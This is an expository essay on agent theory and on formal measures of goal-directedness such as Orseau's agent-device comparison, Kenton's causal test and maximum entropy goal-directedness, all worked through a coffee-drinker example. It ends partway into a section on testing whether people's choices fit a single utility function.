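# Are humans goal-directed agents, and how does language separate goals from means?

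## What do agent theorists mean by a goal, a means and a goal-directed agent?

Agent theory is the study of systems that choose their actions in pursuit of a goal. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all contributed to it. Its basic object is the goal-directed agent, a system whose behaviour one can explain by citing a goal and the information the system has about how to reach it. People are the usual example, but whether they fit the description is a hard question, because the disciplines define such agents differently and psychology for a long time had little use for goals. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, recounts how stimulus–response psychologists openly ridiculed talk of goal-driven action before Miller and colleagues made goals a subject of research again. He thinks psychologists still have a poor understanding of what a goal is and how it controls an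 action.

### Basic terms

A goal is a state of the agent or the world that the agent acts to bring about or keep. A means is an action or method that might achieve it. For example, a person who wants coffee in the morning might go to her kitchen or, if she has run out, to a café. Having coffee is her goal, and going to either place is a means to it. Psychologists often use "goal" slightly differently, to mean the representation of the wanted state in the agent's head. Austin and Vancouver, whose definition Hommel quotes, call goals "internal representations of desired states". Some theorists doubt that any such separate representation exists.

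Some goals serve other goals. If she wants coffee only because she wants to be awake for a meeting, coffee is a subgoal. A final goal is one she wants for itself. (Writers on AI tend to say "instrumental" and "terminal".) One rough way to find a final goal is to keep asking why. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, remarks that certain answers, such as comfort, food or the absence of pain, normally end the questioning. Where it ought to end is partly a philosophical question. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the examples of a hedonist, for whom happiness may be final, and a deontologist, who may put following a moral law above everything else.

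A policy is a rule that sets what an agent does in each situation, or with what probability. It is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. "Kitchen if the tin is full, otherwise café" is a policy, but it contains no goal. Someone who had learned the rule by rote and did not care for coffee would make the same trips. A policy also doesn't have to involve visible planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chess program that searches through a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once, and counts the network as planning implicitly. Because a policy contains no goal, some computer scientists make the goal a separate component in their definition of an agent. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), an agent has a goal specification, which may be partial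 and may evolve, and it generates its policy as it goes along. A robot that follows a predefined trajectory is not an agent on this definition, even if its movements are useful.

A utility function, u, assigns a number to each outcome, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Agents seldom know for certain what an action will lead to, so the theory weights each number by its probability. The expected utility of an action a is

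EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose that coffee at home is worth 10 to the coffee drinker, coffee after a walk to the café 7, and no coffee 0, and that she has time for only one trip. If p is the probability that the tin has coffee in it, the kitchen has an expected utility of 10p and the café, which never runs out, has 7. She should try the kitchen when p is above 0.7. If she remembers filling the tin yesterday and puts p at 0.95, the kitchen wins by 9.5 to 7; if she thinks she finished it and puts p at 0.1, the café wins by 7 to 1. Her utilities are the same on both mornings. Only her information differs, and with it her choice of means.

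Reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error, uses a reward function instead. The function assigns a number to each experience, and the agent is meant to maximise the total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer chooses the reward, but the trained system may not have the goal that the designer had in mind.

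AI researchers use "goal" in at least two senses, as Dennis (2020) points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. In one sense, a goal is a quantity to maximise. In automated planning, it is a state that the agent either achieves or does not, so the aim would be "enough paper clips" rather than "as many paper clips as possible". The coffee drinker's goal looks like the planning kind, because after one cup she has what she wanted. Much of the literature, however, treats "goal" and "utility function" as synonyms.

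### Three ways to define an agent

In the oldest family of definitions, which comes from economics and game theory, an agent is whatever maximises expected utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds the condition that the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. On this definition, a pattern in the coffee drinker's choices would show that she has a goal, without our needing to know what goes on in her head. As the tin becomes less likely to be full, she should switch to the café, and if the café moves further away, she should switch later.

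The thermostat, which turns on a boiler when the room falls below a set temperature, is the standard test case at the other end. An engineer could write a utility function for it (1 when the room is at 20 degrees, 0 otherwise) that would make its switching sensible. Theorists in this family who want to exclude the thermostat must therefore require more than a utility function that fits its behaviour. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) limits agency in the relevant sense to systems that assign utilities to possible outcomes and select accordingly. A robot taxi does this when it scores routes by time, cost and comfort, but a thermostat does not. If fit alone is enough, the thermostat counts as an agent, and perhaps everything else does too, since every behaviour fits some utility function.

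Dennett instead based his definition on prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up (the physical stance) or from what its designer meant it to do (the design stance), as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour shown on its dial. We can also take the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett counts any system as a believer in the full sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

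So a neighbour who saw the coffee drinker empty the tin last night will predict a trip to the café, and if such predictions keep coming true, they are the evidence that she wants coffee. But Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, observes that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and the other way round. A walk to the café fits a wish for coffee and a belief that the tin is empty, but it fits a wish for company and a belief that the tin is full equally well. We can tell these explanations apart only by observing her on many mornings that differ in the relevant respects.

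One objection is that the strategy works on anything. Dennett concedes that a lectern behaves just like a rational agent who believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, so attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't improve our predictions. With people, it improves them a great deal. He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for shares. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett insists that although we choose whether to adopt the stance, whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

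Dennett is willing to attribute about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires to a thermostat, all of them very thin. Nothing inside the device is about heat in particular, since it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to other equipment. If it were given eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other uses would fit it, until it made sense to say that it had beliefs about the particular room it was in. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in this transition. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for AI safety researchers, recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a system as an agent instead of arguing about whether it is one.

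Students of animal learning have generally wanted more than good predictions. They define an agent as something that acts because it represents an outcome and how its action affects that outcome. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, require evidence that an action rests on a desire and on an "instrumental belief", a belief about what the action brings about. This definition suggests two tests. If the coffee drinker learns that the tin is empty, she should stop going to the kitchen. If she has already drunk three cups at a friend's house, she should lose interest in both the kitchen and the café. The second test is an everyday version of what psychologists call outcome devaluation. If she walks to the kitchen regardless, coffee is not the goal of the walk, even if she says it is.

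A creature's behaviour can serve it well without being goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pecking died away, so the food came back, the signal meant food again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. This cycle occurs twice in the record Heyes and Dickinson print. A bird that knew what its pecking did would have left the signal alone. In natural surroundings the same pecking would have looked rational, because evolution had fitted it to those surroundings, so unnatural conditions are better for telling whether behaviour is goal-directed.

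A thermostat fails this standard because it does not represent the causal link between its switching and the room's warmth. If it were wired to an air conditioner instead of a boiler, it would keep switching the machine on as the room got colder. It does have a setpoint, which one could call a representation of the state it maintains, and its sensor registers the effect of its switching as the room warms up. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes one way of producing goal-directed behaviour as comparing an inner representation of the goal with the actual state and then altering the actual state, and a thermostat does something similar. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also places the thermostat below the minimum for an agent, because it has a setpoint and little else. Some biologically minded theorists exclude it for a different reason. In *A Matter of Time*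 (2026), the most basic goal of an autonomous organisation is to remain viable, and the organisation generates that goal itself. An outsider assigns a machine its target, so adding sensors to a thermostat would not meet this objection.

The demand for causal knowledge may be too strict. Okasha thinks an animal might act from something like a belief and something like a desire without being able to learn which action produces which reward. Still, an actual animal can meet the predictive definition without meeting the representational one. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to scan the route in advance. Experiments that Okasha cites suggest that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Someone who assumed the spider had planned its route would often predict its path correctly but be wrong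 about how it found the path.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, a writer on AI safety, took up these definitions in "Goals and Agency", part of his *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), to examine whether advanced AI systems would pursue large-scale goals of their own. He first distinguishes an agent's own goals from its design objectives, which are what evolution or an engineer selected it to do well. An insect can serve its colony without understanding what it is doing. A coffee machine's design objective is to make coffee, but the machine has no goals of its own.

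He then criticises each of the available frameworks. Expected utility can describe practically any behaviour, so it is too broad to constrain our expectations. The intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have, and nobody knows this for a very large neural network. He adds that neither framework allows for bounded rationality, where a system tries to achieve something without taking the best actions to do so. He therefore thinks we have to look at the cognition inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues had defined an optimiser in this way, as a system that searches internally among possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo calls this definition promising, but he doubts that anyone knows what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. He also objects that the definition does not distinguish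 a planner from a blind procedure that improves things by small local steps.

These objections don't apply equally to people. We have prior knowledge of what people tend to want, so the complaint against Dennett is much weaker. Dennett also allows for imperfect reasoners, at least in outline, since he starts from perfect rationality and revises downward, though he sets the hard cases aside. The objection to expected utility still stands, and Ngo illustrates it with an example about coffee. If utility is 1 when a person gets a coffee and 0 when she doesn't, her expected utility is the probability of getting one, and she ought to order ten cups to make sure that at least one arrives. Nobody does this. She might want to save money, but Ngo suggests that even if money were no object, she may simply be thinking "get a coffee" and not "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". One could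 rescue the theory by adding a small penalty for surplus cups, but Ngo's complaint is that such a fix is always available.

Ngo's own proposal is a list of traits that come in degrees: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large and distant effects, internal unity, and flexibility when circumstances change. People have all of these traits but fall short on several, because they follow rules whatever the outcome, have internal conflicts, and change their minds. He also prefers to think of goals as expressed in the agent's own concepts, which may concern rules or ways of thinking as well as states of the world. He acknowledges that the list is incomplete. A commenter objected that an agent that plans and ranks outcomes still needs an objective to rank them by, so the proposal still depends on the problematic notion of a represented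 objective, only less visibly. Ngo replied that his version relies on the agent representing the values of its choices, and admitted that he did not know how much of an improvement that was.

### Three questions about people

Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, suggests that people easily get confused about this subject because most of the agents we watch closely are built like us. In these agents, features that could exist separately always appear together, so we use one word for them all. We tend to mix up at least three questions when we talk about people.

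Whether people have goals depends on the definition. On Dennett's definition they clearly do, because predicting people by their beliefs and desires works almost all the time. On a representational definition, the question is empirical. According to Okasha, the ethologist David McFarland held that even human behaviour is not really goal-directed and that natural selection has given us the delusion that it is. Hommel, more moderately, warns that a goal may be chiefly in the head of the observer who finds the behaviour intelligible, but he accepts evidence that people activate codes for the expected effects of a movement before they make it.

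An agent could have goals without having a single permanent one. The formal theory usually works with one utility function. According to a familiar argument, a perfect maximiser would never knowingly change that function, because the change would look like a loss when judged by the current one. Dennis replies that no real agent has a perfect model of the world, so it might change its utility function by mistake, and that agents that reason by other methods might change theirs on purpose. People can have several goals at once, as when the coffee drinker also wants to save money and be on time. Hommel describes human action as a compromise among many criteria of different origins and strengths, with no guarantee that the result is coherent.

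The formula for expected utility separates what an agent wants (the utilities, u) from what it knows about getting it (the probabilities, P), but this notation is not evidence that people store their goals separately from their means. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) distinguishes accounts in which the thought of a goal calls up the action that has procured it before from accounts in which considering an action calls up its outcome. In both, the mind uses a link between the action and the outcome. A person might have a goal for "coffee", to which she can attach the kitchen or the café as needed. Or she might have only "coffee from the kitchen", learned as one piece, and be briefly unsure what to do when the coffee tin is empty.

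## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that all behaviour maximises some utility function, an objection that any measure of goal-directedness has to meet. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the argument to him and gives it in roughly the following form. Suppose that last week a woman went to the kitchen on Monday and the café on Tuesday, and on Wednesday stood for an hour at a bus stop where no bus was due. We can define a utility function that is 1 if she does exactly what she did that week and 0 if she does anything else, and her behaviour maximises it. If she had spent Wednesday in bed, a different function would have fitted her just as well. So we learn nothing about her from the fact that her behaviour maximises some utility function.

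*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the argument that, because all behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, behaviour can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The argument depends on a very permissive idea of what a utility function can be about. If we only consider functions that put coffee above no coffee, the hour at the bus stop no longer looks optimal. The formal measures all restrict the candidate functions or penalise complicated ones, and most disputes about these measures are about how to choose the restriction.

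In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggested looking at how a system behaves in new circumstances. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out its move from the rules, assuming that the opponent will play as well as possible. The other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first program then still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. Shah thinks that when we say something pursues a goal, we mean that we can predict what it will do in a new situation by asking what would best achieve the goal. He admits that he can't say in theory why "win" should count as a goal and "follow this table" should not. His criterion does not require a stored goal, and he thinks many people are goal-directed although no goal is "baked into the brain".

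A purely predictive definition is also weakest in new circumstances. Commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Shah pointed out that even if a system has behaved like a rational agent in every situation we have observed, this alone does not explain why it should keep doing so in new ones. The author replied that we can require the predictions to hold in new situations too, but agreed that expecting them to hold would take assumptions about the system's inner workings. Shah accepted this.

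### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the question into a comparison between two hypotheses. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system pursues it more or less competently. Each hypothesis gives the observed behaviour a certain probability, and if we start out thinking them equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

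P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the candidate rules.

A falling stone counts as a device because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agent even without searching. Described as a device, it is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description that predicts a lot of its behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as an agent.

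Orseau and colleagues' experiments used a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The candidate goals for an agent are the four balloons. A candidate rule for a device chooses the next move based on the last move and the kind of cell ahead. These two inputs have 24 combinations, each of which can lead to any of four moves, so there are 4²⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴, rules. An agent may deviate from pursuing its goal, and a device from following its rule, at an unknown rate.

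We can apply the same formulas to the coffee drinker. Suppose that on half of all mornings only the kitchen has coffee, because the café is shut, and on the other half only the café has it, because the tin is empty. We watch her for ten mornings, five of each kind, and she always goes where the coffee is. Let "coffee" be the only candidate goal, and treat all error rates as equally likely in advance. The agent hypothesis then gives her behaviour a probability of 1/11. The device hypothesis needs a separate entry for each kind of morning. Each entry gives her five choices a probability of 1/6, so together they give 1/36. The probability that she is an agent is therefore 36/47, or about 0.77, and after a hundred such mornings it would be 0.96. The agent hypothesis does better because one fact, that she wants coffee, explains her choices on both kinds of morning. For someone who went to the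 kitchen on all ten mornings, the probability of being an agent would be about 0.01, but it would also be 0.77 if the candidate goal were "be in the kitchen".

The model allows for people changing their minds by assigning a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a switch of goals at step t. A woman who turns back halfway to the café to fetch her purse can therefore still count as an agent, provided she doesn't switch goals constantly.

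The verdict also depends on how much weight each hypothesis gets in advance. Orseau and colleagues consider allowing every rule that a computer could follow and giving shorter rules more weight. But "want coffee and work out how to get it" is itself such a rule, so an agent can also be described as a device by adding a general program that turns goals into actions. That program adds the same length to every description, which limits how much the agent hypothesis can ever be favoured. They suggest penalising slow computations instead, but this can make everything look like an agent, so they also add extra weight in favour of devices. They call this a relative definition of agency, and an observer who chose different weights could reasonably reach a different verdict.

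### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this method in *Discovering Agents*. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, the record of its behaviour is already too short for a description in terms of goals to be any shorter. In the coffee example, observing one morning leaves the probability at exactly one half. Second, the method considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent, because it is optimal for stopping the water.

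"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe does not, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It ends up on the side it aims for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and aiming left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that wants cheese should start aiming left. It should also aim left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice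 changes so that the mouse usually slides to the side opposite the one it aims for. The change in the ice is the better test, because a mouse merely drawn towards the smell of cheese would keep aiming right.

Kenton and colleagues formalise this with causal diagrams that have two layers. In the first, arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and from there to its reward. The second shows the "mechanisms" behind these variables, such as how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, and what rule the mouse follows. If changing the ice or the cheese changes the mouse's rule, the choice is a decision. An algorithm can use such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are the objectives they serve. The mouse must have a chance to notice the change, so an experimenter who secretly moves the cheese once learns nothing about the mouse's goals. Similarly,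 someone who secretly empties a housemate's coffee tin one night learns nothing about the housemate's goals.

Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies people as agents, since people usually change what they do when told that their actions have new consequences. A mouse is harder to test because it has to learn the new consequences by trial. An existing thermostat does not count as an agent, because it would not adapt to being wired to an air conditioner. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning systems, since the training process adapts but the resulting policy is fixed. One could ask this about people too, since a route to work that a woman once chose for good reasons may have become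 a fixed policy.

This test is fairly easy to pass. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that the conditions used in AI are generally much looser than those applied to human agency. A person who passes has shown that the consequences of her actions affect what she does. The test gives only a yes or no, so it does not distinguish someone who always adapts from someone who adapts occasionally.

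### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that comes in degrees. They also objected that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a "mechanism". One can draw the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much Dennett's intentional stance helps us predict a system.

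To use it, we first propose a utility function u, such as 1 for getting coffee and 0 for not getting it. We then need to know what behaviour this goal would lead us to expect, without assuming that the person is perfect. For each level of expected utility that it is possible to reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means. Call the set of these policies Π_u. The score of an actual policy π is

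MEG_u(π) = max over π* in Π_u of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π*(D | Pa_D) − ln (1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the person makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The formula takes the policy in Π_u that best predicts what the person does and measures how much better its predictions are than uniform guessing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For a single decision, the policies in Π_u have a simple form known as softmax:

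π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a | s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′ | s)),

where EU(a | s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β says how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the better option every time.

Take the coffee drinker again, with her two equally frequent kinds of morning and two places to go. If she always goes where the coffee is, the best-fitting β is infinite. The prediction is then certain and correct, so its logarithm is ln 1 = 0, and uniform guessing has ln ½ = −0.693. Her score is 0 − (−0.693) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the highest possible for one choice between two options. If she goes where the coffee is 90% of the time, whichever kind of morning it is, the best-fitting β is ln 9, or about 2.2, and her score is

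0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.693 = 0.368.

Someone who always goes to the kitchen finds coffee there half the time. The utility "gets coffee" therefore predicts his choices no better than guessing, so he scores 0 for that utility but 0.693 for "is in the kitchen".

| Person | Score for "gets coffee" | Score for "is in the kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes where the coffee is | 0.693 | 0 |
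| Goes where the coffee is 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0 |
| Always goes to the kitchen | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always goes where the coffee isn't | 0.693 | 0 |

In the bottom row, someone who always avoids coffee scores as highly as someone who always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the person's results are to be an accident, and consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could give such people a negative score instead.

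Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the score, because β becomes ten times smaller. A person also scores 0 for anything she can't affect. If nothing she does changes the outcome, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random one chooses every action with equal probability, so it predicts her behaviour no better than guessing. For the same reason, a function that assigns the same utility to everything always gives a score of 0, even though every behaviour maximises it.

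If we don't know what someone wants, we can pick some variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. Shah's objection can return if the variables include the person's own actions. Some utility function rewards exactly those actions, so any policy without randomness gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave out the actions and use only variables that the actions affect. The person doing the measuring chooses the variables, and the man in the kitchen can look aimless or single-minded depending on which ones they choose.

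A high score also requires that the goal be hard to reach by accident. If both the kitchen and the café always had coffee, the coffee drinker's choice between them would be no evidence that she wanted any. MacDermott and colleagues tested this requirement in a simulated grid with a cliff along one side and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the optimal policy's score for the official goal dropped from 37.8 to between 17 and 22. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent was heading for the nearest squares of the enlarged goal, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better.

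Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure goal-directedness without proposing a particular goal. They ask how likely a policy is to result from drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, compared with drawing a policy at random. They also consider rewards that are zero almost everywhere, because an agent needs foresight to do well on these. In artificial environments with ten states, the most useful feature was whether the policy contained actions that leave the agent where it is, which optimal policies tend to avoid. They then fine-tuned a language model in two ways, scoring it either on every word-piece or on one chosen at random, and trained a classifier to tell the resulting models apart by their internal activity. The classifier still worked on models trained with different data. But scoring a model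 on one word-piece is only an analogy for giving it a distant goal, and the classifier may have detected effects of training that are unrelated to goals.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that the observer brings. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They then argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior choice. If a man feels his way with a stick, we may draw the boundary around the man alone or include the stick. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which causal variables we put in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.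 A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has, on one reading, achieved its goal. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if we look at how its outputs vary with its inputs, but not if we look at the rule, which never changes.

The coffee example supports this. "Kitchen if the tin is full, otherwise café" counts as an adaptive policy when calculating MEG but as a fixed one under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The man who always goes to the kitchen scores 0 in one frame and 0.693 in another. But I think frame-dependence is less damaging than it may sound. A train's speed is also relative to a frame, and once we choose one, the train has a definite speed. Likewise, once we fix the variables and the candidate goals, we can calculate the score. We still need to ask whether some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but they mention that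 predictive power might be a principle for choosing. They present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments concern the mouse example used to explain MEG. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese. The same happens if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 in these cases, as it should be for an outcome the mouse can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest available score, so all behaviours are rated equally goal-directed.

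This reply works only if a score of 0 means "has no goal". MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that reading, a grid without cheese is a bad experiment. Still, the case matters for people, who often want things they can't get. A woman who searches every cupboard in a house without coffee scores 0 for "gets coffee", though anyone watching would know she wanted some. Her score would reflect that goal only if we included mornings when one of the cupboards did contain coffee.

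Their argument from granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not come if it could only eat the cheese later. The coffee drinker might want coffee, caffeine, or something warm to hold. If these always come together, she scores the same on all three utility functions. We can separate them by offering her decaffeinated coffee or hot water, but a goal can always be described in more detail, and no finite set of tests can cover every detail. Experiments can rule out particular rivals, which is often enough, but they can't single out one exact goal.

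Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice after the same cheese. If mouse A walks away from it, mouse B has to decide whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what A expects B to do. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, but MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and they require assumptions about what the players know and whether they are cooperating. People's choices often depend on each other's expectations in this way. The coffee drinker's fellow customers can be treated as part of the environment if they behave in much the same way whatever she does, but a colleague racing her to the last cup can't be. Rajcic and Søgaard note that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

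Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. In one experiment, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. The researchers infer that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it, which suggests that a goal need not leave any standard mark. The result does not refute Xu and Rivera, who used internal activity instead of raw weights and asked how a model had been trained, not which of two tasks it was doing.

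Someone may also fail to reach a goal because she lacks the ability. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for this. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, one estimates a system's capabilities in controlled tests, works out the best it could do with them, and compares this with what it does. If the coffee drinker's memory of whether the tin is empty is right only 70% of the time, and she always acts on it, she finds coffee on 70% of mornings. That is the best she can do without checking, so by this standard she is fully committed. Someone with a perfect memory who also finds coffee 70% of the time is not fully committed, because she could do better.

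If we calculate MEG from where the coffee really is, both score 0.082. If we calculate it from what each remembers, the forgetful woman scores 0.693 and the other still scores 0.082. So we can make the same correction with MEG if we know what information a person is acting on. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that correcting for capability could in theory handle cases like the black hole. That correction would not help with granularity, because knowing what a woman is able to do doesn't tell us whether she wants coffee or caffeine.

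### What a score could establish about a person

We could use a measure like MEG to find out which goals predict a person's choices, and how well, if we had a list of candidate goals and a record of choices in situations where those goals require different actions. For example, we might find that "gets coffee" predicts what a woman does in the morning much better than "is in the kitchen" does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a record of behaviour alone isn't enough to calculate MEG, so we would also need to know what would have happened if she had gone elsewhere. This is easy enough to find out when she is choosing between a kitchen and a café, but very hard when she is choosing a career.

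Someone who had learned the rule "kitchen if the tin is full, otherwise café" by rote would also score 0.693, so a high score would not show that she has the goal in mind. To tell whether she has the goal or is following the rule, we would have to change what the actions do, as Kenton and colleagues recommend. Suppose her housemate starts keeping tea in the tin and tells her so. If she wants coffee, she should now go to the café even when the tin is full, but if she is following the rule, she will go to the kitchen. Going to the café would be clearer evidence than going to the kitchen, because she might want coffee and still go to the kitchen if she wasn't listening or didn't believe the housemate.

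We also couldn't learn from the score whether coffee is her final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice affects a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one. If going to the right place helps her stay awake in a meeting only by getting her coffee, she will score at least as high for coffee as for staying awake, even if she dislikes the taste. To find out which she wants for its own sake, we would need to break the connection, for instance by cancelling the meeting and seeing whether she still goes for coffee.

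A person's score also depends on the situations in which we observed her. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a small difference at the start leads them into different surroundings. Two women might have the same tastes, but if one lives above a café that never closes, her choices would give little evidence that she likes coffee. Finally, a person can score highly for several goals, such as coffee at breakfast and saving money at lunch, without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other.

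## Do people choose as if they were maximising one fixed utility function?

A single utility function can describe a person with several goals only if she trades them off at the same rate from one choice to the next. Economists have worked out what this requires and tested whether people's choices meet the requirements.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities.

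- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
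- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to the same gamble with B in place of A.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit, so u and 2u + 3 describe the same preferences. The numbers come from the continuity condition. On a scale from 0 for no coffee to 10 for coffee at home, café coffee is worth 7 to the coffee drinker because she is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 70% chance of coffee at home with a 30% chance of none.

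The theorem doesn't require an agent to calculate anything, and it leaves open whether anyone's preferences meet the conditions. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that people often confuse the theorem with a separate claim, that a sufficiently capable agent will satisfy the axioms. People usually support that claim with money-pump arguments. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he likes better. After three swaps he has his first contract back and is $60 poorer. Thornley argues that such arguments, unlike theorems, rest on substantive assumptions about how the agent would behave.

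### Checking choices without knowing the utility function

Suppose that a woman has 10 euros a week for coffee and chocolate, both of which keep. In the first week a packet of coffee costs 1 euro and a bar of chocolate 2, and she buys 2 packets and 4 bars. In the second week the prices are the other way round, and she buys 4 packets and 2 bars. Each purchase costs exactly 10 euros:

first week: 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10; second week: 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

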